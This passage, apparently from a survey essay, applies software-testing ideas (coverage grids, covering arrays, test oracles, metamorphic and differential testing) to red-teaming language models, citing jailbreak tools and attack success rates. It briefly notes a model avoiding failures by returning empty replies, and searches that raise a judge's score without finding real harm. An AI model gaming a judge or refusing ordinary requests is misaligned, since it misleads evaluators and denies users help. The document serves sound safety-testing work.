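Part of the trouble may be that neurons are the wrong unit. The clown example assumes that one neuron detects noses and another detects red, but a single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers who study the inside of these models have therefore looked for better units, commonly using a sparse autoencoder. This is an additional network that learns to describe a layer's activity as a combination of many "features", with only a few active at a time. Some features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a writing style.

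A tester could define feature coverage as the share of features that at least one prompt activates. If the list of features and the activation threshold stay fixed, this measure has all three properties that Kim and colleagues require. It could also be easier to act on than neuron coverage. A tester who learns that no prompt has activated a feature for medical advice can ask the model for medical advice, but a tester who learns the same about neuron 2,817 has little idea what to try next.

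A readable list of features might not help find failures. The features depend on the text the researchers used to train the autoencoder, so the list may leave out rare behaviours that a red team is looking for. Feature coverage could also miss a harmful reply that comes from a new combination of features, if earlier prompts had already activated each feature separately.

The experiments on neuron coverage suggest two tests of feature coverage. Prompts that cause failures should add clearly more feature coverage than harmless prompts in the same templates. Given the same computing time, a search guided by feature coverage should also find more failures than one that keeps the same number of prompts at random.

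## Coverage measured by categories and requirements

In most red-teaming reports that mention it, coverage means that testers tried at least one prompt for every item in a list, or every cell in a grid, of topics, harms and styles. Rainbow Teaming, for example, uses a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles. Measuring this kind of coverage does not require looking inside the model. Its precedent in software is partition testing rather than code coverage. Partition testing is a black-box method in which the tester divides the possible inputs into classes and tries something from each.

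### The category-partition method

*The Category-Partition Method for Specifying and Generating Functional Tests* (Ostrand and Balcer, 1988) turned this older practice into a procedure. The tester reads the program's specification and lists categories, which are properties of the input and the program's environment that affect what the program should do. The tester then divides each category into choices, groups of values that the program should treat similarly. For a sorting program, one category is the length of the list, and its choices might be 0, 1, 2 to 100, and more than 100. A test frame combines choices from different categories, and the tester turns it into a test by picking specific values.

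The number of frames grows quickly. Ostrand and Balcer's example, a simple command that finds a pattern in a file, has seven categories with two to four choices each, which gives 1,944 frames. Many are impossible, such as an empty pattern that contains several blanks, and ruling these out leaves 678. Testing each of four error conditions only once reduces the number to 125, and doing the same for three unusual conditions reduces it to 40.

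The method assumes that inputs in the same class behave alike, so that if one exposes a bug, the others would too. Ostrand and Balcer acknowledge that testers can't count on this. If every class were uniform, one correct result from each would prove the program correct.

### Covering pairs instead of everything

Suppose a red team describes its prompts by five features, such as topic, style, language, length and persuasion technique, and each feature has ten values. There are 10⁵ = 100,000 combinations. Pairwise testing needs far fewer tests because it requires only that every pair of values from different features appear together in at least one test.

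Five features form ten pairs, and each pair of features has 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of values, so there are 1,000 value pairs to cover. One test covers ten of them, so the team needs at least 100 tests. A construction from Grömping (2026), in *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables*, shows that 121 are enough. It works for prime numbers, so start with 11 values, numbered 0 to 10. For every choice of two numbers a and b, write a test whose five features are

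a, b, a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b

keeping only the remainder after division by 11. Any two of these five values determine a and b, so each value pair occurs exactly once in the 11 × 11 = 121 tests. The features have only ten values, so the team then replaces every 10 with any value from 0 to 9. This leaves all the required pairs in place.

The smallest possible number therefore lies between 100 and 121. According to NIST, the US standards institute, the exact minimum for such problems is generally unknown. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Lei and Kacker, 2008) reports a similar figure for a larger case, in which 180 tests cover all pairs of values for 20 sensors with ten values each. Those sensors have 10²⁰ possible combinations of values.

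Pairwise testing is the simplest useful case of t-way testing, which covers every combination of values from any t features. A set of tests that does this is called a covering array. With v values per feature, it needs at least vᵗ tests, as Colbourn (2004) notes in *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays*. For the five features above, that means at least 1,000 tests for all triples and 10,000 for all combinations of four.

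Testing pairs of input values often suffices in ordinary software because most failures depend on only a few values. In a NASA database application that Kuhn and colleagues describe, 67% of failures depended on one value, 93% on at most two, and 98% on at most three. But in an aircraft collision-avoidance module with planted faults, pairwise tests detected only 53% of the faults, and detecting all of them took five-way tests. These figures come from conventional programs, so it would take separate experiments to learn how many features of a prompt must combine to make a language model fail.

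### ASTRAL's grid of 420 cells

*ASTRAL* (Ugarte, Valle and colleagues, 2025) explicitly applies this kind of coverage to language models. Its black-box criterion combines 14 safety categories (such as self-harm and financial crime), six writing styles (such as slang and role play) and five persuasion techniques (such as citing an expert), which gives 14 × 6 × 5 = 420 cells. ASTRAL also supports pairwise testing, which would need only 84 tests, but the experiments used every cell.

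GPT-3.5 wrote three prompts for each cell, 1,260 in total. It could draw on 20 example prompts per safety category that had already produced unsafe replies. The second version of the tool added examples of each style and persuasion technique, and the full version also searched recent news for topics. Another copy of GPT-3.5 judged the target models' replies. For comparison, Ugarte and colleagues drew 1,260 prompts from an existing dataset, BeaverTails, taking 90 from each of the same 14 categories.

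| Target model | Unsafe replies, BeaverTails | Unsafe replies, first version of ASTRAL | Unsafe replies, full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 26 | 54 | 59 |
| GPT-4o | 34 | 62 | 76 |
| GPT-3.5 | 107 | 216 | 265 |
| Mistral | 128 | 267 | 340 |
| Llama 2 | 8 | 20 | 54 |
| Llama 3 | 59 | 72 | 71 |
| Vicuna | 240 | 282 | 315 |
| All seven | 602 | 973 | 1,180 |

The full version found almost twice as many failures as the dataset. (The paper's text gives the full version's total as 1,126, which leaves out Llama 2.) All these models are now outdated, but the more important question is how much the grid contributed. All versions of ASTRAL covered the same 420 cells, yet their totals ranged from 973 to 1,180, so something other than coverage caused that difference. The gain over BeaverTails could also come from the example prompts, which Ugarte and colleagues had selected because they worked.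 A fairer test of the grid would give the same generator the same examples and let it choose styles and persuasion techniques freely.

A filled cell may also contain a prompt that does not test what the cell is meant to cover. One published example is a question about how to discipline a child without physical or emotional abuse. A helpful answer to that question is not a failure, and it does not show how the model handles requests to harm children.

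### Do prompts in one cell behave alike?

ASTRAL's results allow a check of the assumption behind partitions, that prompts in the same cell produce the same result. Each cell has three prompts, so if all three always got the same verdict, the number of failures in each safety category would be a multiple of three. For GPT-3.5 and the full version of the tool, the count is not a multiple of three in 11 of the 14 categories, so each of those 11 contains at least one cell with mixed results. The true number of mixed cells could be much higher. Some of the mixing may come from judge errors or randomness in the model's replies rather than from the wording of the prompts.

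Wording matters within a topic. Each style had 210 prompts, spread evenly over the 14 safety categories. On GPT-3.5, 116 of the role-play prompts (55%) drew unsafe replies, compared with 16 of the slang prompts (8%). A grid that listed only topics would have put both styles in the same cells. The pattern also changes from model to model. On Llama 2, role-play prompts drew only 4 unsafe replies, while prompts in uncommon dialects drew 14. ASTRAL wrote a new request for each prompt instead of paraphrasing one question, so the requests themselves may have differed in how harmful they were.

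GPTFUZZER's experiments come closer to testing paraphrase, because the question stayed fixed and rewriting the template around it could still turn a failed attack into a successful one.

The Llama 2 model that Samvelyan and colleagues retrained is the most striking case. A tester who reused prompts from older grids could have reported full coverage and almost no failures, although a new search over the same cells still found many failures. The example is extreme because the model had been retrained on similar prompts, but it is realistic, since developers do train models on known attacks.

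Running more prompts per cell helps, but it can take many to find a failure. Suppose 10% of the prompts that belong in a cell would cause a failure. Three random prompts would all pass 0.9³ = 73% of the time. It would take 29 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, or about 12,000 for a grid of 420 cells. The other option is to split cells more finely, as software testers do when they suspect that a class is not uniform. A red team usually has to guess where to split, whereas software testers can often find out by reading the code. If a program allocates memory in blocks of 256, for example, then lists just below, at and above that length need separate tests.

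### Coverage of the requirements in a prompt

A tester can also measure coverage by counting written requirements instead of kinds of input. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) does this for tests of programs that language models write from a description, not for safety tests of the models themselves.

In one of their examples, the description specifies a function that averages the whole numbers from n to m, rounds the result and converts it to binary, and returns −1 if n is greater than m. If the model omits the check for n greater than m, a single test with an ordinary range, such as 1 to 5, runs every line of the program. Statement coverage is then 100%, which gives the tester no reason to try n = 7 and m = 5, which would expose the mistake. A count of requirements would show that one of the three is untested.

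The difficulty is deciding automatically which requirements a test exercises. The method works like this:

1. A parser splits the description into separate requirements.
2. A language model reads the description and one test, and estimates the probability p that the test follows from the description. Its "surprise" is −log p.
3. The program repeats step 2 while making the model pay more attention to one requirement. It does this by raising the attention weights on those words towards a target share of 10%.
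4. If the surprise falls by more than a set margin, the test covers that requirement.

In symbols, test T covers requirement Rᵢ if

H(T | Rᵢ emphasised) − H(T | all requirements) < τ

where H is the surprise and τ is zero or slightly negative. Suppose that emphasising the third requirement raises p from 0.60 to 0.75. The surprise falls from 0.51 to 0.29 (using natural logarithms), a change of −0.22, so the test covers the requirement if τ is −0.1. Prompt coverage is the share of requirements that at least one test covers. With the model, threshold and list of requirements fixed, it has the three properties that Kim and colleagues ask of a coverage criterion.

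Tambon and colleagues first checked whether test suites with higher prompt coverage found more faults on two sets of Python problems. For suites of three tests, they estimated with a statistical model that going from no coverage to full coverage raised the chance of detecting a fault by 15 to 39 percentage points on the easier set, HumanEval+, and by 7 to 9 points on LiveCodeBench. The estimates varied with the language model used to measure coverage. The benefit shrank as suites grew.

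They then took faulty programs that an initial set of tests had failed to catch and had GPT-4.1-nano write more tests. Depending on the condition, the model saw either the faulty program with the untested lines marked or the description with the untested requirements marked.

| | HumanEval+ (88 faulty programs) | LiveCodeBench (68 faulty programs) |
|---|---|---|
| Faults detected, guided by code coverage | 16 (18%) | 16 (24%) |
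| Faults detected, guided by prompt coverage | 43 (49%) | 39 (57%) |

Testing guided by prompt coverage detected about two and a half times as many faults as testing guided by code coverage. Code coverage still found nine faults that prompt coverage missed, so the two complement each other.

It is less clear that the coverage measure caused the improvement. A model that sees a faulty program may copy its mistakes into the tests' expected answers. On HumanEval+, the tests guided by code coverage made 54 of the faulty programs behave differently from a correct one, but detected the fault in only 16, because a test also has to state the right answer. The tests guided by prompt coverage made 81 behave differently and detected the fault in 43. Showing the model the description might have produced much of this gain by itself, and the experiment did not test the description without the marks.

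A red team could similarly try to check that each of a developer's written rules for a model has at least one test. The measurement needs access to the internals of the model that reads the rules and tests, but not the target's internals. Deciding whether a prompt tests a rule such as "do not help with fraud" may well be harder than matching a Python test to a sentence about n and m.

### Who chooses the denominator

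A coverage percentage is the number of things tested divided by the number that could have been tested. In branch coverage, the program determines that total, so a branch the tester overlooked still counts as uncovered. The tester decides what goes in a grid, so coverage can reach 100% even if a harm that nobody listed was never tested.

ASTRAL's 14 categories include none for malware or hacking. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) proposes six quite different categories, including factual errors and behaviour that changes after a model update. Two teams using different lists could therefore both report 100% coverage after testing largely different things.

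Testers can also raise the percentage without testing anything new. In Mitra's grid, which was 17% full, the number of filled cells equals the number of combinations of strategy and encoding. If each combination has one filled cell, removing prompt length from the grid would raise coverage to 100%.

A dataset can have many entries in a category and still barely cover an important topic within it. Ugarte and colleagues note that an earlier safety dataset had 839 entries about drugs, but only one mentioned fentanyl, the drug that causes the most deaths.

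People miss categories even when working from a specification. Chen, Poon and colleagues (2004), in *On the Identification of Categories and Choices for Specification-Based Test Case Generation*, asked computing students to list the categories for three business systems. At least one category was missing from 1 of 48 lists for a simple credit-sales system, 23 of 48 for a credit-card system, and all 44 for an airline meal-ordering system, where the lists missed an average of 3.6 categories each. Experienced testers might do better, although many of the postgraduates in the meal-ordering group had worked in the industry. The researchers could identify the gaps by checking each list against the specification, but no specification lists everything harmful that a language model might do, so a red team's omissions are harder to notice.

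A reasonable reply is that requirements coverage in ordinary software has the same limit, and testers still find it useful. Requirements documents leave things out, and testing every listed requirement can't reveal what is missing. Code coverage can't reveal missing code either, since code that the programmer forgot to write has no branches to cover, as in the averaging function.

Results from the category-partition method support this reply. Ostrand and Balcer report that one team used it to write 1,022 tests for a system of about 35,000 program statements, and the tests found 39 bugs. A separate group then tested the same system and found 61 more problems. Nineteen were program faults, and most of the rest were issues such as unclear messages and documentation errors. The partition tests therefore found about two-thirds of the program faults known by the end. Some evidence also suggests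 that testing systematic combinations is more efficient than ordinary practice. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) describe projects at six companies where one team chose tests by hand and another used a pairwise tool. In every project, the team with the tool was more productive at running tests.

The reply justifies using a grid, but it doesn't justify treating the grid's percentage as a measure of safety. A grid keeps a team from writing a thousand prompts about one topic and none about another, and a published list lets other people point out what is missing. Red teams should therefore publish the percentage, the list of cells, and the number of prompts in each cell. They should also give some of the testing to people who have not seen the list, since the second group in Ostrand and Balcer's account found 19 faults after the planned tests were complete.

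## Deciding whether an output is a failure

A tester who has filled every cell of a grid still needs a test oracle, which is a way to decide which replies are failures. Software testers call the difficulty of finding a reliable one the oracle problem. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) collected 694 publications on the subject and sorted oracles into four kinds. The last column of the table applies their scheme to a chatbot.

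| Kind of oracle | Where the verdict comes from | For a program that sorts a list | For a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specified | A formal statement of correct behaviour | The output is in order and has the same items as the input | Written rules about what to refuse |
| Derived | Documents, other versions or other runs | The output matches that of an older sorting program | The reply is no worse than another model's |
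| Implicit | General knowledge about nearly all programs | The program doesn't crash | The reply isn't gibberish |
| Human | A person's judgement | Someone checks the list | Someone reads the reply |

The rule for sorting is an excellent oracle because a few lines of code can check any output against it. A rule such as "Do not help with fraud" is harder to apply because someone or something has to judge whether a reply breaks it.

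Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, so no failure gets past it, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct, so it never raises a false alarm. They note that an oracle generally can't be both. Kaner, in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, treats oracles as rules of thumb that are useful but sometimes wrong.

### Crashes and sanitizers

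A crash is an implicit oracle because it is nearly always a bug, whatever the program is for. A fuzzer can therefore check thousands of runs a second without anyone looking at the output.

But many serious bugs don't cause a crash. A C program that writes past the end of an array may overwrite memory that nothing else is using and carry on normally. Programmers catch such errors with sanitizers, which add checks to a program so that it stops and reports an error when it does something forbidden. *AddressSanitizer* (Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, 2012) describes Google's sanitizer for memory errors. For every 8 bytes of memory, the tool keeps one extra "shadow" byte. A shadow byte of 0 means the program may use all 8 bytes, a number k from 1 to 7 means it may use only the first k, and a negative number means it may use none. The tool also puts forbidden zones around each array and delays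 the reuse of freed memory.

For example, an array of 10 bytes has the shadow bytes 0 and 2. If the program writes one byte at position 12 (counting from 0), the write falls in the second group of 8 bytes, at offset 4. The added check computes 4 + 1 = 5 and stops the program because 5 is more than 2. Without the sanitizer, that write might have had no visible effect.

The checks made programs 73% slower on average in the original tests, and LLVM's current documentation, *AddressSanitizer*, lists a typical slowdown of two times. But the tool found over 300 previously unknown bugs in the Chromium browser. Of the 289 found in the first ten months, 201 were uses of memory that the program had already freed (Vyukov, 2013).

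Serebryany and colleagues report that AddressSanitizer has no false positives, after they fixed a few spurious reports during development. It does miss some errors, so in Barr and colleagues' terms it is complete but not sound. For example, if a program writes to position 500 of a 100-byte array, the write may skip the forbidden zone and land in another valid array.

Sanitizers don't help when a program simply returns the wrong answer. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a short function that tests whether 1 is greater than 255. The version of the GCC compiler that came with Ubuntu 8.04.1 compiled it into code that returned true. Yang and colleagues found 23 bugs in GCC and LLVM, another compiler, that appeared even with optimisation switched off. Twelve crashed the compiler and 11 made it produce a faulty program, so a fuzzer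 that checked only for compiler crashes would have missed almost half of them.

Fuzzing therefore has an oracle problem too, once testers look for more than crashes and memory errors. Nearly all the failures that red teams look for occur without a crash or error, since the model returns a harmful reply in the same way as a helpful one. Some are still easy to detect. For example, if a test gives the model a random password and forbids the model to repeat it, a simple text search will find most leaks, although it would miss a password spelled backwards. For most harms, red teams rely on a judge.

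### How accurate are judges?

Yu and colleagues compared five judges when they built GPTFUZZER. They first defined a jailbreak as a reply that gives the forbidden content, even with a warning (partial compliance), but not one that adopts the role in the prompt and withholds the content (partial refusal). They then hand-labelled ChatGPT's 7,700 replies to their 77 templates, each combined with 100 questions. They used 80% of the labelled replies to train a small classifier based on the language model RoBERTa, and tested all five judges on the other 1,540.

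| Judge | Accuracy | Jailbreaks caught | Refusals wrongly flagged | Time for 1,540 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching refusal phrases | 71.0% | 34.3% | 8.8% | under 1 second |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 67.6% | 12.7% | 3.3% | 4 minutes |
| ChatGPT | 87.8% | 87.8% | 12.3% | 9 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 92.0% | 92.5% | 8.2% | 87 minutes |
| Trained classifier | 96.2% | 94.1% | 2.7% | 37 seconds |

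These figures imply that about 35% of the test replies were jailbreaks. A judge that labeled every reply a refusal would therefore have been 65% accurate, and the moderation service was barely more accurate than that. Phrase matching missed two-thirds of the jailbreaks, presumably because many replies that comply also contain an apology or a warning.

The trained classifier had an advantage because its training and test replies came from the same model and the same 77 templates, and only the test questions were new. A fuzzer soon moves on to templates and models that were not in the classifier's training data, and the classifier may do worse on those.

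Yu and colleagues' labels served as the ground truth, but people disagree about such labels too. In the Rainbow Teaming paper, Samvelyan and colleagues report that four of them labelled 100 replies and agreed with each other 83% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with them 81% of the time and Llama Guard 78%. These figures make the agreement look stronger than it is, because the researchers called about 70% of the replies unsafe, and two people who did that at random would agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time.

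The choice of judge can also change the apparent size of an improvement. Samvelyan and colleagues attacked Llama 2-chat 7B with and without a system prompt that stresses safety. With GPT-4 as the judge, the prompt reduced the attack success rate from 92% to 51%. With Llama Guard as the judge, the rate fell from 95% to 74%, a drop about half as large.

Newer judges have not settled how to decide whether an output is a failure. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran automated attacks on three Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. A fast scorer flagged possible successes during the attacks, and five models from five companies then judged the same 6,840 flagged attempts.

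| Judge | Share of flagged attempts it called harmful |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 66.5% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 66.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 59.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20.0% |

Franco did not have people check the replies on a large scale, so nobody knows which judge was most accurate. But the table implies that GPT-6 Astra Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash disagreed on at least 46.5% of the attempts. If each attempt has a right answer, one of the two was wrong each time they disagreed, so at least one of them was wrong on 23% or more of the attempts. These are difficult cases that another model had already flagged, so error rates on ordinary replies are probably much lower.

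Part of the disagreement may be about what should count as harm. Franco found that about a fifth of a sample of confirmed jailbreaks opened with a refusal or an educational framing and then supplied the content anyway. One output declined to help with emotional abuse, then listed manipulation tactics as things "to recognise". Franco counts this as a jailbreak and warns that anyone who reads only the opening will reach the opposite verdict. Others might reasonably disagree, since a charity for victims of abuse could publish a similar list.

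A written rule for such cases would help. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, reviewed 83 studies in which language models supply oracles for ordinary software, and just over half of the studies used no specification. They suggest asking what one would cite to defend a verdict. Saying that a language model judged the output explains where the verdict came from but gives no reason to trust it. The same judge model deserves more trust when it applies a published rule than when it relies on what it learned in training.

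A judge also needs to see the request. Yu and colleagues describe a reply that advises gathering a skilled team and planning carefully. This advice is harmless on its own, but it is a jailbreak if the request was about committing a crime. The judge that guides the search in Rainbow Teaming compares two replies without seeing the prompts, so it could easily miss a case like this.

### When real failures are rare

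A judge that is right 96% of the time can still be wrong about nearly everything it flags. Suppose a red team sends 10,000 prompts to a model that fails on 10 of them. Yu and colleagues' classifier catches 94% of real failures and wrongly flags 2.7% of acceptable replies. A judge with those error rates would flag about 9 real failures and 270 acceptable replies.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
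|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 9.4 | 0.6 | 10 |
| Acceptable replies | 269.7 | 9,720.3 | 9,990 |
| Total | 279.1 | 9,720.9 | 10,000 |

Only about 9 of the 279 alarms, or 3%, are real. The classifier had the same error rates on Yu and colleagues' own test replies, but about 95% of its alarms there were real because 35% of those replies were jailbreaks.

The red team would report an attack success rate of 2.8% when the true rate is 0.1%. If the developer then fixed all ten failures, the judge would still raise about 270 false alarms. Chance alone shifts that number by about 16 in either direction, so the improvement would be undetectable.

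In principle, one can correct for the judge's errors:

true failure rate = (alarm rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Here sensitivity is the share of real failures that the judge catches. In the example, the correction gives (2.791% − 2.7%) / (94% − 2.7%) = 0.1%, the correct failure rate. But if the false-positive rate were 2.5%, the same 279 alarms would imply 32 failures instead of 10. Yu and colleagues' figure of 2.7% comes from about 27 errors on roughly 1,000 refusals, so the true value could easily be between 1.7% and 3.7%. This uncertainty makes the correction nearly useless when failures are rare, although it works well when they are common.

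Having a person check only the replies the judge flags works better. Checking 279 replies takes far less time than checking 10,000, and in this example the judge misses less than one real failure. A second judge could also help remove false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, both judges would flag about 9 real failures and 7 false alarms. If the two judges tended to make the same mistakes, the second would remove far fewer false alarms.

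Fuzzers mostly avoid this problem because crashes and sanitizer reports are rarely false alarms. They could not work if false alarms were common, since at 3,000 runs a second, a false-positive rate of 2.7% would produce 81 of them every second.

### Searches that find the judge's mistakes

A search makes a false alarm more likely, because it keeps trying prompts until the judge flags a reply. Suppose that a model handles every request properly and the judge wrongly flags 2.7% of its replies. The chance of at least one false alarm is 2.7% after one prompt and, if the errors are independent, 63% after 36 prompts and 93% after 96. A search that stops at the first flagged reply would then return the judge's mistake as its result.

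A search with feedback could do even worse, because it can build on whatever raised the score. Samvelyan and colleagues tested this with a version of Rainbow Teaming that replaced a prompt whenever Llama Guard gave the reply to a new prompt a higher probability of being unsafe. Compared with the normal version, its prompts succeeded more often according to Llama Guard but less often according to GPT-4. The researchers also read the prompts and judged them to be of lower quality. The search had partly been raising Llama Guard's score instead of finding unsafe replies.

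Franco's results show the same effect on a larger scale. Franco counts an attack as successful only if at least four of the five judges confirm it, and reports how many of the attacks flagged by the scorer met that standard. The scorer's flag rates in the table below are calculated from those figures. PAP rewrites a request once using a persuasion technique, with no feedback. TAP grows a tree of prompts and prunes the weak ones, and PAIR refines prompts in several parallel conversations.

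| Attack | Most prompts per request | Opus 4.8: flagged | Opus 4.8: confirmed | Fable 5: flagged | Fable 5: confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAP | 1 | 5.4% | 3.0% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| TAP | about 36 | 15.7% | 8.5% | 8.4% | 5.0% |
| PAIR | 96 | 49% | 7.7% | 16% | 4.7% |

On Opus 4.8, the panel rejected flags on about 2% of requests for PAP, 7% for TAP and 42% for PAIR. On Fable 5, the figures were 0.4%, 3% and 11%. Longer searches produced more rejected flags on both models, as expected if longer searches find more of the scorer's mistakes. The increase is smaller than the one calculated for independent errors, probably because a scorer tends to give similar replies the same verdict. PAIR was also run on only some of the harm categories, so part of its higher rate may be due to the requests it was given.

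The scorer's results would have made PAIR look by far the strongest attack on Opus 4.8, with a success rate of 49%. The panel's judgments put TAP slightly ahead of PAIR and both below 9%. Using the same judge to guide a search and to report its results is likely to produce errors of this kind. AFL is less prone to them because its oracle doesn't guide its search.

### What repetition, comparison and panels repair

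Asking the same judge several times reduces random errors. If a judge is wrong 10% of the time at random, a majority of three votes is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But a judge that misreads a certain kind of reply will probably misread it all three times. A search is likely to find these consistent errors, since a prompt that fooled the judge by luck may not do so again.

Rainbow Teaming normally uses pairwise comparison, in which a judge model decides which of two replies is worse. Samvelyan and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models agree with people more often on such comparisons than when they score one reply at a time. Judging each pair in both orders cancels any preference for the reply that comes first. Judging takes four of the seven model calls in each iteration, more than writing and answering the prompt. A comparison produces a winner even when both replies are harmless,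 so it can guide a search but can't be used to count failures.

A panel helps when one judge has a weakness that the others don't share. Its results depend on how many votes the tester requires. The next table gives Franco's success rates for TAP and PAP together, the only attacks tried on all three models.

| Votes required | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 10.4% | 4.5% | 9.9% |
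| 2 of 5 | 9.9% | 4.1% | 9.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 8.7% | 3.5% | 9.4% |
| 4 of 5 | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| 5 of 5 | 1.4% | 0.8% | 4.1% |

Fable 5 has the lowest failure rate under every voting rule. Opus 4.8 has a higher rate than Fable 5.1 if one or two votes are enough to count an output as a failure, and a lower rate if the rule requires three or more. The absolute rates are much less certain than Fable 5's ranking, since the rate for Opus 4.8 varies more than sevenfold across the rules. If all five votes are required, no output counts as a failure unless Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strictest judge, votes that it is one.

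An unusually lenient judge can also skew the verdict. An earlier version of Franco's study used three judges, one of which confirmed 99–100% of the flagged attempts and, according to Franco, effectively decided the vote alone. Testers should therefore publish each judge's confirmation rate separately, as Franco does.

Franco's panel judged only the attempts that the scorer had flagged, so it could remove false alarms but not find missed failures. This matters when comparing the models, because Franco used a different scorer for the TAP attacks on Fable 5.1. The panel confirmed 94% of that scorer's flags, compared with 54% and 60% for TAP on the other two models. The new scorer may have been better, but it may also have been stricter about what it flagged, in which case it could have missed more real failures. Having the panel judge a random sample of unflagged replies would help to settle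 this.

A judge that checks only for harm will also pass a model that doesn't answer. Fable 5 returned an empty reply to 44% of the TAP and PAP prompts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among the attempts that received an answer, Franco found that TAP succeeded in 9.7% of cases against Fable 5 and 10.1% against Opus 4.8. Most of Fable 5's advantage against TAP therefore came from not replying. Not replying may be a good defence, but a tester who wants a useful model needs a second oracle to detect unnecessary refusals.

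### Metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing checks whether related inputs give suitably related outputs, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer. Barr and colleagues use the exponential function as an example. A tester may not know the correct value of e^0.3 or e^−0.3, but their product must be 1. If a program's two answers multiply to 1.2, at least one is wrong.

The relation doesn't have to be numerical. A search for pages that contain "cat" or "dog" should return at least as many results as a search for "cat" alone, and a tester can check this without knowing how many pages either search should return.

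Ren and colleagues' fuzzing experiments relied on one such relation, that small edits to a text should not change how a model classifies it. About 16% of their randomly edited texts led to failures. A useful relation for safety is that a model that refuses a plain request should also refuse the same request inside a story. Yu and colleagues' tests of their original templates indicate how often older models violated this relation. For the average question, 57 of the 77 templates worked on Vicuna-7B (74%), 22 on ChatGPT (29%) and one on Llama-2-7B-Chat (1%). Each success is a violation if the model refused the plain question.

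The tester still needs a way to tell refusals from compliance, and a judge can still get this wrong. The relation also has to allow for variation in wording, because two good replies to the same question are rarely identical. For programs with random outputs, Barr and colleagues describe statistical versions that compare results over many runs. A chatbot tester could compare the refusal rates for the two forms of a request.

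Metamorphic testing is especially useful for detecting unfair treatment, which may not show in any single reply. For example, a model might advise one job applicant to ask for a salary of $60,000 and an otherwise identical applicant with a different name to ask for $70,000. The advice to ask for $60,000 may look reasonable on its own.

A relation gives false alarms if the change alters what the request means, as happened with the rewrites that gradually turned a question about burglars into one about how locks work. A bigger limitation is that the method finds only inconsistency. A model that helps with fraud however the user words the request satisfies the relation, and so does a model that refuses everything. The method also doesn't detect a false medical claim that the model repeats in reply to every version of the question.

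### Differential testing

In differential testing, testers give the same input to two or more systems that should agree, and investigate when the outputs differ. Yang and colleagues test compilers this way with their tool Csmith, which generates random C programs. A script compiles each program with several compilers, runs the resulting versions and compares the number each one prints. If two compilers produce the same number and a third produces a different one, the third is probably wrong.

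In three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs this way, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority, which blocks a release. Every compiler tested both crashed and silently produced wrong code when given valid programs.

The comparison works only if each program has exactly one correct result. The C standard lists 191 kinds of operation whose effect is undefined, such as adding 1 to the largest signed integer, and 52 more for which a compiler may choose between several behaviours. If Csmith's programs used any of these, two correct compilers could produce different results. Much of the tool's 40,000 lines of code serves to prevent this.

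A prompt to a language model rarely has one correct reply, which makes it harder to know what a disagreement between models means. Samvelyan and colleagues dealt with this by sticking to trivia when they used Rainbow Teaming to find questions that Llama 2-chat 7B gets wrong. They had no answer key, so they asked the 70-billion-parameter version the same questions. A judge then checked whether each question was factual and objective, and whether the larger model's answer was better. About nine in ten questions in the final grid passed both checks. In one, the smaller model named the ship in *Moby-Dick* as the USS Enterprise, and the larger one correctly named the Pequod.

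Another example is the question of where the equation for the strength of gravity was first proposed. The smaller model answered "Galileo", which isn't a place, and the larger one answered "Cambridge", which is debatable. The larger model is only a reference and can also be wrong, so the test would have missed the error if both models had made it.

Safety testers could similarly look for requests that one model fulfils and others refuse. Franco's results suggest this would work for some harms. Attacks on requests about developing software exploits succeeded 21.9% of the time on Opus 4.8 and never on the two Fable models, so a comparison should expose nearly all of those failures. TAP succeeded on 18.6% of child safety requests with Opus 4.8, 10.2% with Fable 5 and 5.5% with Fable 5.1. Some of these failures probably overlap, and a comparison would miss any request that all three models fulfil.

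Unrelated compilers seem to share errors rarely. Yang and colleagues never saw two of them give the same wrong output, and suspect this is because compilers represent programs internally in very different ways. They mention an earlier experiment in which independently written versions of a program shared a substantial number of errors. Language models are probably more like those programs than like compilers, because many of them learn from much of the same text. This is a reason not to trust a panel of model judges completely, even when the judges come from different companies.

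Developers can also compare a system with its own previous version, but the test then treats the old version's faults as correct behavior. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured a similar problem in ordinary software. They planted faults in 145 past changes to three Python projects and had a language model write tests for the faulty code. Between 8% and 17% of the tests enforced the fault, passing on the faulty code and failing on the correct version. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. Tools in practice would probably do worse, because they usually discard any test that fails on the current code, including every test that reveals a fault.

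A developer who used Fable 5 as the reference for Fable 5.1 would have the same problem. The comparison would probably show that the newer model is easier to persuade, since PAP's success rate rose from 0.4% to 7.6% (though Franco also used a newer attacker model for the second figure). But attacks on Fable 5 succeeded for 21.7% of misinformation requests, and the comparison would miss any false story that both versions wrote.

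## Counting distinct failures and comparing tools

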